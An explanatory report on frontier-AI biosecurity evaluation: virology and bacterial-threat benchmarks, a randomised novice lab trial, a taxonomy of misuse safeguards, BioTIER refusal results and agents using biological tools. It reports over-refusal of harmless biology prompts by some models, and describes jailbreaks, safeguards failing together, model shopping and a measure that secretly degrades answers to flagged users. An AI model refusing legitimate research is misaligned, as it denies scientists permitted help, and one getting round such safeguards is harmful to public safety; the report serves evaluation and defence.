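SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. The test has 322 questions about laboratory experiments, many about experiments that went wrong, and includes original photographs and microscope images. The questions cover what virologists learn from doing the work as well as from reading. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, which would be a poor test of virology knowledge, and anything overtly hazardous. The remaining questions cover methods that both a vaccine researcher and an attacker might use.

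Questions like these often have no textbook answer, so SecureBio relied on agreement among a few virologists for each scenario, according to its *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. A typical question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out every correct one. For comparison, SecureBio gave virologists 15 to 30 minutes per question and let them use anything except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

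The experts' score is low partly because an answer counts only if the test-taker judges every statement in the question correctly. If a question has five statements and a virologist has an independent 74% chance of judging each one correctly, the virologist will get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74 to the fifth power). A model with an 85% chance on each statement would score 44%. A score can therefore double with a much smaller improvement in knowledge.

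| Model | Score | Virologists it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release (April 2026) | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, pre-release (June 2026) | About 54% | All |

The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the VCT. Companies therefore never had a period when they could cite their models' failure on the test as reassurance. The VCT has been more useful for measuring progress. Epoch AI noted that it was an exception among biological benchmarks because models had not yet come close to a perfect score, and the best 2026 scores still leave plenty of room for improvement.

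The Forum also seems to have helped spread the VCT. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", according to *Biological weapons development* on TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI abilities. The European Commission's AI Office has hired a consortium that includes SecureBio to develop evaluations for the EU's AI Act, and SecureBio plans to bring the VCT into that work (SecureBio, 2026). At least three of the consortium's members have had grants from the AI Safety Fund: SecureBio, Nemesys Insights and FAR.AI, which leads the consortium.

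### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

Nemesys Insights, working with Frontier Design Group, took a different approach to its benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It started from what an attacker would have to do and worked down to the wording of individual questions. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels. Broad categories of activity, such as producing an agent, divide into elements, and elements into specific tasks. Each task has queries, the questions an attacker might need answered, and each query has prompts, the exact text a tester types into the model.

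The prompts are grouped by task because an average score can hide a danger. In an example from Ackerman and colleagues, a model fails 75% of a benchmark's questions, but the 25% it answers correctly add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. A tester who looked only at the average would think the model was weak. With the grouping, the tester could see where the useful answers cluster and strengthen the safeguards there.

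Ackerman and colleagues also wanted to include attackers with little skill, who they think are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. They included matters outside biology, such as how an attacker avoids attention, while most benchmarks test only the science.

The main rule for choosing prompts was that a good answer should be both a misuse concern and hard to get from ordinary search tools. Ackerman and colleagues reasoned that a model adds little by repeating what is already on the web, unless it saves a lot of time. The rule builds this baseline into the questions, whereas most benchmarks ignore it. It also means the questions will go out of date quickly as search tools improve. The first paper covers only the structure, leaving for later papers how the team turned queries into prompts and measured which prompts revealed the most about a model.

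This benchmark is partly a list of what an attacker would want to know, whereas the VCT covers methods with obvious legitimate uses. The Frontier Model Forum announced in June 2025 that the dataset and papers would follow after a review for information hazards. Its year-end annual report still listed them as forthcoming.

### The laboratory trial

Neither benchmark involves novices, so the Forum joined Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, to fund a randomised trial of whether novices could use a model's answers. The Packard Foundation also contributed. Active Site, a small research non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

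Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They worked individually in the laboratory five days a week, for a total of 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. These models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block hazardous biology, so the trial came closer to measuring the models' capabilities than the help the public could get from them.

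All participants, including those who would later work without AI models, first had four hours of training in how to use them. They then got a fully equipped laboratory, a list of goals and almost no instructions. They had to work out which methods to follow and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The study had five tasks. Three "core" tasks stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Active Site used a virus that can't reproduce by itself and does not cause disease. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

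The team's preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models succeeded at all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The rates for each task come from Active Site's plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and from the paper.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
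| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

There was no sign of a benefit from models on the main outcome (P = 0.759). If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time.

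Models seemed slightly more helpful on individual tasks. In cell culture, the success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher for people with models, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That result calls for some caution because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If models had no effect on any task and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result. But people with models also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more likely.

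The people with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of people with models than without them completed each step, except the last step of assembling DNA.

### How much uplift the trial leaves open

Based on pilot work, Active Site had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and it chose the size of the trial to detect a gap that wide. The actual success rates were near 6%, so the trial was much too small to detect a modest effect, and one or two lucky participants could change which group did better.

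After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated how likely it had been to detect effects of different sizes. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial would therefore usually have found no significant difference even if the models had nearly doubled the number of novices who succeeded.

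The team combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. From this, the team estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate would mean that 28% succeed with AI assistance, and the interval would run from 15%, a slight hindrance, to 52%. The model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

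This pooled estimate is the better evidence against a very large effect, though the team designed the analysis after seeing how few people were finishing. Other versions of the statistical model produced similar overall estimates. On this evidence, a tenfold uplift in mid-2025 looks very unlikely, while a 1.5-fold uplift looks entirely plausible. None of the companies has defined "significant" numerically in its framework, so it is unclear whether a 1.5-fold uplift would count.

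Five people in the internet group, all with almost no laboratory experience, completed all three core tasks in eight weeks using search engines and videos. More than half of the group kept their cells alive, a skill many biologists consider something people learn from a mentor. In an account from METR, one of the trial's senior authors counts this baseline for what novices can do with the internet alone among the trial's main gains, because experts had disagreed about it for years.

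These percentages don't measure the chance that a novice could make a weapon. Active Site made success easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, keeping the tasks separate, simplifying some of them, and choosing a virus that is easier to make than influenza. But participants also had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, which made success harder. There is no good way to estimate the combined effect of these differences.

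### Why the models helped so little

The participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day and turned to them more often than to any single website. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description of it.

The models could give participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. An experienced biologist might have caught the models' errors or asked better questions.

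Some participants also used the models poorly. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although the VCT shows that models can interpret photographs of experiments that have gone wrong. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture, which makes it harder to attribute the result to a lack of effort.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

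### A fourfold gain at the computer

Eight days after the trial paper, researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). It found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that interval is just above the top of the interval for the trial's pooled estimate. Both studies used models from much the same generation, so newer technology can't explain why the results differ so much.

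The 57 participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did different work, answering difficult questions or completing programming tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The eight sets of tasks included the VCT and LAB-Bench. In such a study, someone else has framed the problem, and a participant can give the question to one model and check the answer with another. A novice at a lab bench sees only that the cells have died and has to work out what to ask, then carry out the advice by hand.

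The models often did better alone than with a novice. If a model can already answer a question, a person who passes the answer on will look much more capable, even without understanding it. That is real uplift for the planning and computer work in an attack, but it is much weaker evidence about the hands-on work.

The fourfold figure also comes from a small sample. Only ten participants did the written and multiple-choice tests, each working sometimes with models and sometimes without, and the other 47 mostly did one computing task each. Some participants had tested AI models before, which makes them unusual novices, and a few found some of the questions online. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare them, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. These problems may have inflated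 the estimate, but they would have to account for a great deal of it to bring it down to the trial's 1.4.

So the two results are compatible. By mid-2025, models had greatly reduced how much biology a person needed to know to answer a hard question, but they had reduced the skill needed to act on the answer much less.

### What experts had predicted

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

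| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, though, so the difference could partly be noise. All the groups expected models to help, and the typical forecaster expected them to more than double the success rate.

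Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial's result had surprised most of them, but a small change is sensible because novices' laboratory skills are only one of many things that affect the risk.

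The forecasters put the risk at 0.7%, about twice their earlier figure, when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the model group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. But they had just overestimated the models' help by a wide margin, and their new predictions stay very close to the one result they had seen.

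### The case for a repeat

No public repeat of the trial with newer models has surfaced, although Active Site says it is committed to running more trials. The evidence is quickly becoming outdated. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks of the trial, and OpenAI has since released several stronger generations of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models it covers as highly capable in biology, which under the company's framework means they could meaningfully help novices. People have also had another year to get used to working with AI, and agents can now do some of the computer work that the novices failed to complete in 2025.

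According to the METR account, companies can't just run such a trial before each release because they usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. Four new frontier models came out during this trial. The proposal is to test several companies' models together about twice a year, with quicker benchmarks in between. If a trial showed that a model was more helpful than expected, its developer could then tighten the safeguards. This would not work for a model that people can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

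The trial cost $1.9 million, roughly what the Forum could spend on all its programmes in 2025. Two such trials a year would cost more than its entire revenue, and the money left in the AI Safety Fund might cover one. The cost would be trivial for the member companies. According to METR's account, a shortage of skilled people is the greater obstacle, since four of them had to work on this trial for more than a year.

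Repeating the trial with novices would also not show how much Anthropic's and OpenAI's models help experts, which is now the question that matters most to both companies. A trial with experts would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research itself could produce something dangerous.

### How independent the research was

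The companies had an interest in the trial's outcome, so it matters who controlled it. A finding of little uplift supports releasing models with lighter safeguards, and Google had already used preliminary results when it judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below its biological threshold.

When the Forum announced the trial, it promised that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings and decide whether and when to release them. The board that Hong and colleagues thank in the paper has ten members, including Meserole, the Forum's executive director, and a representative of Sentinel Bio. It advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Most people would not call this board independent, because two of its members came from organisations that had paid for the study, and one of them, Meserole,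 answers to a board of company executives.

The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it or over how Active Site ran the trial. Hong and colleagues also thank 15 named employees of the six member companies for help with design and operations. Some of that help was probably unavoidable, because only the companies could provide models without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues declare no competing interests.

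The result itself would have been hard to manipulate. The team registered its main outcome before the participants started, and its full statistical plan before anyone on the analysis side knew who had been in which group. The statistician drew the random assignments from a public source of random numbers so that others could check them. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site did change a few rules. After the trial ended, for example, it lowered the standard for producing the virus. But it made these changes before the groups were revealed, and it disclosed them.

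The funders' influence over the design is harder to rule out. The choices of trial length, task difficulty and amount of training in AI could each have hidden a benefit. But there is no sign that the funders pushed for a trial that would find no benefit. Active Site assumed in its planning that models would double the success rate, and the paper prominently reports the results that suggest some uplift. Sentinel Bio, whose purpose is to prevent pandemics, had no obvious reason to want a reassuring result.

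The AI Safety Fund has become less independent. In its 2024 call for proposals, when Meridian managed it, the fund said that it "is independent of its funders" and that applicants would not be excluded for holding critical views of them. Since mid-2025 the fund has been managed by the Frontier Model Forum, whose board includes representatives of its member companies. On the fund's current page, the Forum still describes the research as independent but does not repeat the assurance about critics. It has not explained who now judges applications.

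The grants don't suggest that the Forum avoids critics. SecureBio received money from the fund and still reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol refused too few high-risk requests. But SecureBio also depends on the companies for early access to their models, and an evaluator in that position has to consider how its findings might affect future access as well as future grants. An outside administrator with its own selection panel, like the one the fund used to have, would remove part of this problem at little cost.

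### What the public got to see

Under the Forum's reporting tiers, the detailed methods of an uplift study should be shared only within trusted networks, but Active Site published many of them. It released the success criteria for each task, which models participants used and how often, how the team analysed the results, and the analysis code. The list of public materials does not include the participants' conversations with the models, which would be the most sensitive part. The forecasts also record in advance which results would change people's minds, which McCaslin and colleagues ask for in their stricter standard.

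The benchmarks fit the tiers more closely. SecureBio publicly describes the VCT and its scores, and shares the questions with AI safety teams, regulators and academics. The bacterial prompts, which could help an attacker more directly, went through a hazard review first.

Active Site could be so open partly because the materials were harmless and partly because the result was reassuring. The advisory board could have delayed or stopped the paper. If 40% of the model group had succeeded, the public might have learned only that a registered trial had taken place.

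The Forum has said little about the trial since announcing it. It did not mention the trial in its December 2025 annual report, and it lists no announcement of the results among its publications and news through July 2026.

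## July 2025 to July 2026: safeguards against biological misuse

The laboratory trial used models without their usual filters, so it could not show how well companies' protections work. On 30 July 2025, while the trial was still running, the Forum published *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, which lists 21 protections that could help stop someone from using a frontier model to cause a biological catastrophe. Members had already promised in their frameworks to apply safeguards to models that reach a threshold, but had not specified which safeguards suit biology.

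The Forum does not recommend any combination of the 21 measures or rank them by effectiveness, because researchers are still working out how well each one withstands new kinds of attack. A company could therefore use the catalogue to find options, but not to decide whether it had done enough. The catalogue also leaves out measures that protect the safeguards themselves, such as ways of preventing jailbreaks.

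### Five functions

The Forum sorts the measures by what they do and by whether they apply to the model, the system around it or society. It also marks which technical measures all six members mention in their frameworks, which only some mention, and which are experimental.

| Function | Level | In all frameworks | In some frameworks | Experimental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting capability | Model | none | Data filtering; targeted unlearning (also marked experimental) | Specialised models with narrower abilities; teaching the model false information |
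| Shaping behaviour | Model | Refusal training | Training on feedback from other AI models | Adversarial training |
| Detecting misuse | System | Automated monitoring of requests and answers | Purpose-built classifiers; monitoring of users over time | Access that depends on user and context; secretly slowing or degrading answers |
| Controlling access | System | none | Staged release; blocking users in sanctioned countries | Identity checks; limits on how models work with biological tools |
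| Supporting outside defences | Society | not marked | not marked | not marked |

All six frameworks mention only refusal training and automated monitoring. The Forum marks nearly half of the 15 technical measures as experimental. These marks record what companies have written, so a company may use a measure without mentioning it, or mention one that works badly. (The marks are not quite consistent either. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attempts to trick it, appears only as experimental, although a footnote lists it among the techniques in OpenAI's framework.)

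*Data filtering* removes hazardous material from a model's training data. Developers find this material with keyword lists or with software trained to recognise it. But vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge, and the Forum warns that a model may infer dangerous information from harmless sources. Filtering seems to last better than safeguards added later. Research cited in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing those safeguards. Makers of biological tools also favour filtering. For example, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Earlier research had not tested how durable filtering is in such tools.

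*Targeted unlearning* is meant to remove a dangerous ability from a model after training, which costs less than retraining the model from scratch. The Forum concedes that people may be able to reverse it with fairly modest effort.

In *refusal training*, developers show a model examples of requests to decline and of helpful, harmless answers. People then compare the model's answers, and developers train it further to produce the kind people prefer. But the model still has the underlying knowledge. Jailbreaks can get around the refusals, and anyone able to retrain the model can remove them.

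*Automated monitoring* uses software, often another language model, to check requests and answers for signs of danger. It can block legitimate science and miss a harmful purpose that isn't visible in any single message. Some companies therefore also watch how each user behaves over time, though the Forum says this is hard to do without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Checking only their professional credentials might not have stopped them.

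One experimental measure is to slow down or degrade the answers given to users flagged as suspicious, without telling them. Unlike a refusal, this does not prompt an attacker to try something else. But a researcher flagged by mistake could unknowingly act on bad information.

In a *staged release*, a company first gives a new model to a small group under close monitoring, then widens access as the controls prove effective. Monitoring gets harder as the group grows. *Identity checks* could let a company give verified researchers answers that it withholds from the public, but they add delay, raise privacy concerns and can fail when someone uses a stolen identity.

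The Forum calls *synthesis screening*, one of the outside defences, a "critical chokepoint" because a digital design is harmless until someone makes it. Sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. AI companies can help by sharing information about threats and improving the screening software. But the databases are incomplete, and in July 2025 no law required sellers to screen, so some did not.

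The Forum includes defences its members don't control because other developers may eventually release equally capable models without safeguards. The members' own protections would then stop only attackers using the members' products.

### How layers combine

The Forum's main argument for using several safeguards is that imperfect measures can protect well together if they fail in different cases. In a hypothetical example, a company's filters miss 10% of 1,000 misuse attempts, so 100 get through. The model's refusal training misses 20% of those, leaving 20, and DNA sellers miss half of the remainder, leaving 10. With all three layers, 1% of the attempts succeed, compared with 10% with the filters alone.

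The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the 100 attempts the filters missed all involve a topic that everyone has overlooked. At worst, the other two layers also miss all 100, and 10% of all attempts succeed. Refusal training would still miss 20% of all attempts and the DNA sellers 50%, so testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem.

Even independent layers protect less well against someone who keeps trying. An attacker with a 1% chance each time has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, so it matters whether the company notices the repeated attempts and closes the account. If people can download the model, an attacker can run it without the filters and train away its refusals. The DNA sellers are then the only remaining layer in this example, and half the attempts succeed.

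External filters compensated for weak refusals in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Without the filters, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests about evading DNA screening, while versions with the filters on blocked every one. SecureBio considers both safeguards important because a jailbreak might defeat the filters, or a company might switch them off for trusted users.

### How models' safeguards compared in 2026

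The Forum said in 2025 that the field needed standard ways of testing safeguards, and SecureBio published one, a benchmark called BioTIER, in July 2026. It has 398 hazardous prompts that a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts. Many of the harmless ones are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, so a model that refuses prompts because they contain alarming words will refuse too many of them.

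SecureBio ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Unless a company's filters had already blocked a response, three other models voted on whether it contained the substance of what the user had asked for. *BioTIER* reports that the models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate, and eight of the company's models refused more than 90%.

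SecureBio tested four leading models again in July, only weeks after their first tests.

| Model | Developer in the Forum? | Hazardous prompts refused, first test | Refused, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Yes | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | No | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Yes | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all list refusal training and automated monitoring in their frameworks, yet their test results differed widely. In the first test, xAI, which is not a Forum member, did better than two of the three. A company's use of a measure from the catalogue is therefore little evidence of how strictly or how well the company applies it.

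Gemini's improvement came from safeguards outside the model. At first, none of its refusals came from an external filter, but by July almost all did. Google's change hardly affected Gemini's answers to harmless prompts, so stronger protection does not always make a model less useful.

The results also show safeguards failing together on one topic, which SecureBio has not named for safety reasons. It accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt about it. BioTIER tests models as customers receive them, so these prompts had got past both the models' training and any filters the companies were running.

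BioTIER scores measure each company's refusal policy better than they measure danger, so a high score does not prove that a model is safe. The prompts are single questions in English, without jailbreaks, and SecureBio did not judge whether the answers were correct or would help anyone. Several AI firms, which SecureBio does not name, helped pay for the work. SecureBio says no funder had a role in the prompts, the analysis or the paper.

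### The cost of refusing too much

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Most of the prompts it failed to answer were close to dangerous subjects, and it did better on general biology.

A later Anthropic model was much stricter. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October. A week later it answered 56.7%, apparently because Anthropic had adjusted its filters. It still refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts. Over roughly the same month, refusals by xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80%. The protections a company describes in its safety report at launch may therefore change within a few months.

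Models may also refuse the wrong requests. The biology software company LatchBio built a benchmark that, according to *BioTIER*, has 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. LatchBio has an interest in this result, since its customers presumably dislike needless refusals. But the finding is plausible because ordinary virology uses many alarming words that a disguised request may avoid.

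Needless refusals also add to the commercial pressure on companies to be lenient. The Forum's unpublished material on dual-use prompts addresses this problem, but outsiders can't tell whether it has made members' policies more alike. The July results suggest that those policies still differed widely.

### Open and closed models

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers. Of the open-weight models in SecureBio's July results, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most hazardous prompts, at 47.1%. The most permissive of the 52 models tested was also open-weight, and it answered 95% of the hazardous prompts at least some of the time. SecureBio calls searching for a model that will answer "model shopping", and no single company can prevent it. However, a model that answers may still be wrong, and the most permissive models were mostly older or smaller.

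The gap has narrowed a little since then. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes an open-weight model that refused 64.6% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. It had the second-highest refusal rate of the 13 open models the company compared. Reflection AI ran each prompt three times instead of ten and used different models as judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable with SecureBio's.

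Beam's refusals seem to depend mainly on training that a user could undo. The company removed duplicates, personal information and explicit content from its training data. It also plans to filter the data for individual harms, and that filtering would probably be harder to undo.

Reflection AI tested 13 open models on SecureBio's questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. They scored between 48.3% and 61%, well above the 31% needed to beat the median expert, and Beam scored highest. The company nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material risk compared with similar open models. This is the moving baseline problem again, because the rating depends on how risky other open models already are.

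Closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. On that estimate, even if closed models refused every harmful request, they would delay a patient attacker by only a few months. The delay is still useful, because governments and DNA sellers can use it to strengthen their defences, and some attackers won't wait for open models to catch up.

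### Agents and biological tools

On 31 July 2026, a year after the catalogue, the Forum published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief on what may happen when AI agents operate specialised biological software. The catalogue had left this combination for future work. The brief describes two kinds of risk.

AI agents may lower the skill that an attacker needs. Using advanced biological tools takes some knowledge of biology, to choose the right tool and interpret its output, and some knowledge of computing, to prepare the data and connect the tools. An agent can do part of this work for its user, making existing abilities easier to reach even if it discovers nothing new. Automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers could extend this help to some of the physical work.

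Agents may also increase the maximum harm that experts could cause. A skilled team can already run the tools, but agents might let it explore far more designs and coordinate projects too complicated to manage by hand.

There is more evidence for the first risk. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can manage the first steps of working with such tools, which could reduce the expertise people need. It recommended targeted tests of agents' design abilities. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards rebuilt published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them, and its versions reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance. The Forum discusses the second risk mostly as a possibility, and public evidence about it is scarce.

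As an invented, harmless example, suppose students try to design an enzyme for washing clothes in cold water. Two out of 100 succeed with a chatbot alone, because it can't do the specialised calculations. Three succeed with a design tool alone, because most can't get it to run. Forty succeed with an agent that operates the tool for them. Someone who had tested the chatbot and the tool separately would conclude that neither was much use to a beginner.

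The Forum therefore wants evaluators to test agents and tools together, including how well agents choose tools and carry out long sequences of work. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 partly do this. They include the simulated laboratory workflow and an exploratory test, described by Turner, of whether a model can invent new methods for computational biology. OpenAI grades a method's novelty separately from how accurately it predicts results. A model that did well on both might be able to build better tools as well as use existing ones.

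Recent experiments suggest that safeguards inside individual biological tools are not enough. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants developers to coordinate protections across the model, the software that lets it act, the tools and the systems they run on. For riskier work, it suggests restricted access, extra authorisation, logging and human review.

Monitoring also has to change for agents, because a filter built for a chatbot checks a question and an answer. An agent may produce hundreds of commands, programs and data requests that are ordinary individually but suspicious as a sequence. The Forum notes that developers may struggle to find suitable data to train filters to recognise such sequences. Developers also can't see what happens in the many biological tools that run outside their own systems.

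### What changed in a year

| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | People misusing a model | Agents and biological tools working together |
| Possible sources of harm | Malicious users | Non-experts, experts (including states), and agents acting with little human involvement |
| Biological tools | Mainly one experimental safeguard, limiting how models work with them | The main subject |
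| Signs of misuse | Requests, answers and users' behaviour over time | Also commands to tools, running code and access to data |
| Trusted users | Identity checks marked experimental | Access for trusted users suggested before wider release |
| What members do | Marks show which measures their frameworks mention | No comparable record |

The common threshold of May 2025 concerned help for non-experts, so the attention to experts and to agents acting by themselves widened the Forum's concerns. Some of the advice became more tentative. In 2025 the Forum called it "critical" to verify that safeguards work after a company puts them in place. In 2026 it wrote that developers "may also be well-positioned" to limit how agents interact with biological tools, depending on how they release their models.

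Societal defences are prominent in both briefs, and by 2026 the Forum was also citing an open letter that called for mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders. This emphasis suits the AI companies because it puts part of the burden on DNA sellers and governments. The evidence on open models also supports it, since screening can stop an order whichever model the customer used.

The 2026 brief has no equivalent of the marks in the 2025 catalogue, which showed that all six members mentioned refusal training and only some mentioned data filtering. The newer brief doesn't show which members log their agents' use of biological tools, require extra authorisation or have a person review risky work. The Forum could add similar marks without revealing how any of the safeguards work.

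## 2024 to 2026: what the companies jointly asked governments to do

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make the screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory. The Forum did not sign the letter but cited it in July. In its own submissions to government, the Forum asks for research, testing and guidance rather than a binding law on biology.

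### What the Forum asked for

The Frontier Model Forum has a policy against lobbying, and it seems to have stayed out of legislation. In September 2026 the Forum listed five public comments, all to federal agencies or the White House, and one appearance before Congress. None of them is about a particular bill, and the Forum is not known to have publicly backed or opposed one.

When the Forum launched, Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He also expected officials to rely on the industry's expertise because the technology was so new. By Fagan's definition, the Forum has lobbied at least six times, though mostly by answering questions that officials had asked. The testimony and three of the comments touch on biology.

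In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum (2024) responded to NIST 800-1, a draft guide from the US standards agency on managing the misuse of powerful models. The Forum asked NIST to define the danger explicitly as *marginal risk*, which, like uplift, is judged by comparison with existing tools. It also asked NIST to specify which outside experts developers should consult. For threats involving synthetic biology, it recommended microbiologists, virologists and other scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. The Forum also wanted NIST to distinguish more clearly between a model and the product built around it, and argued for testing both, because filters can change how the product behaves.

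Another of its requests would have let companies disclose less. NIST's draft advised developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail to reproduce it, and to share their methods and results. The Forum asked NIST to emphasise that such details could help attackers. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. The Forum suggested that developers publish some of their questions and keep the rest private, an early version of the position it took in its reporting tiers six months later.

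That autumn NIST's AI Safety Institute asked for information about AI models built for chemistry and biology. The Frontier Model Forum works on general-purpose models, so its *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) deals mainly with what might happen when the two kinds of model are combined. The Forum said experts had done very little to work out how such combinations could enable an attack. It asked for that analysis, tests based on it, and research on which steps of weapon development a language model could help with. It also encouraged NIST to look for ways to share what it learned with the Department of Energy, which had its own programme on AI for science, and said AI safety institutes could help set norms for reporting biological tests.

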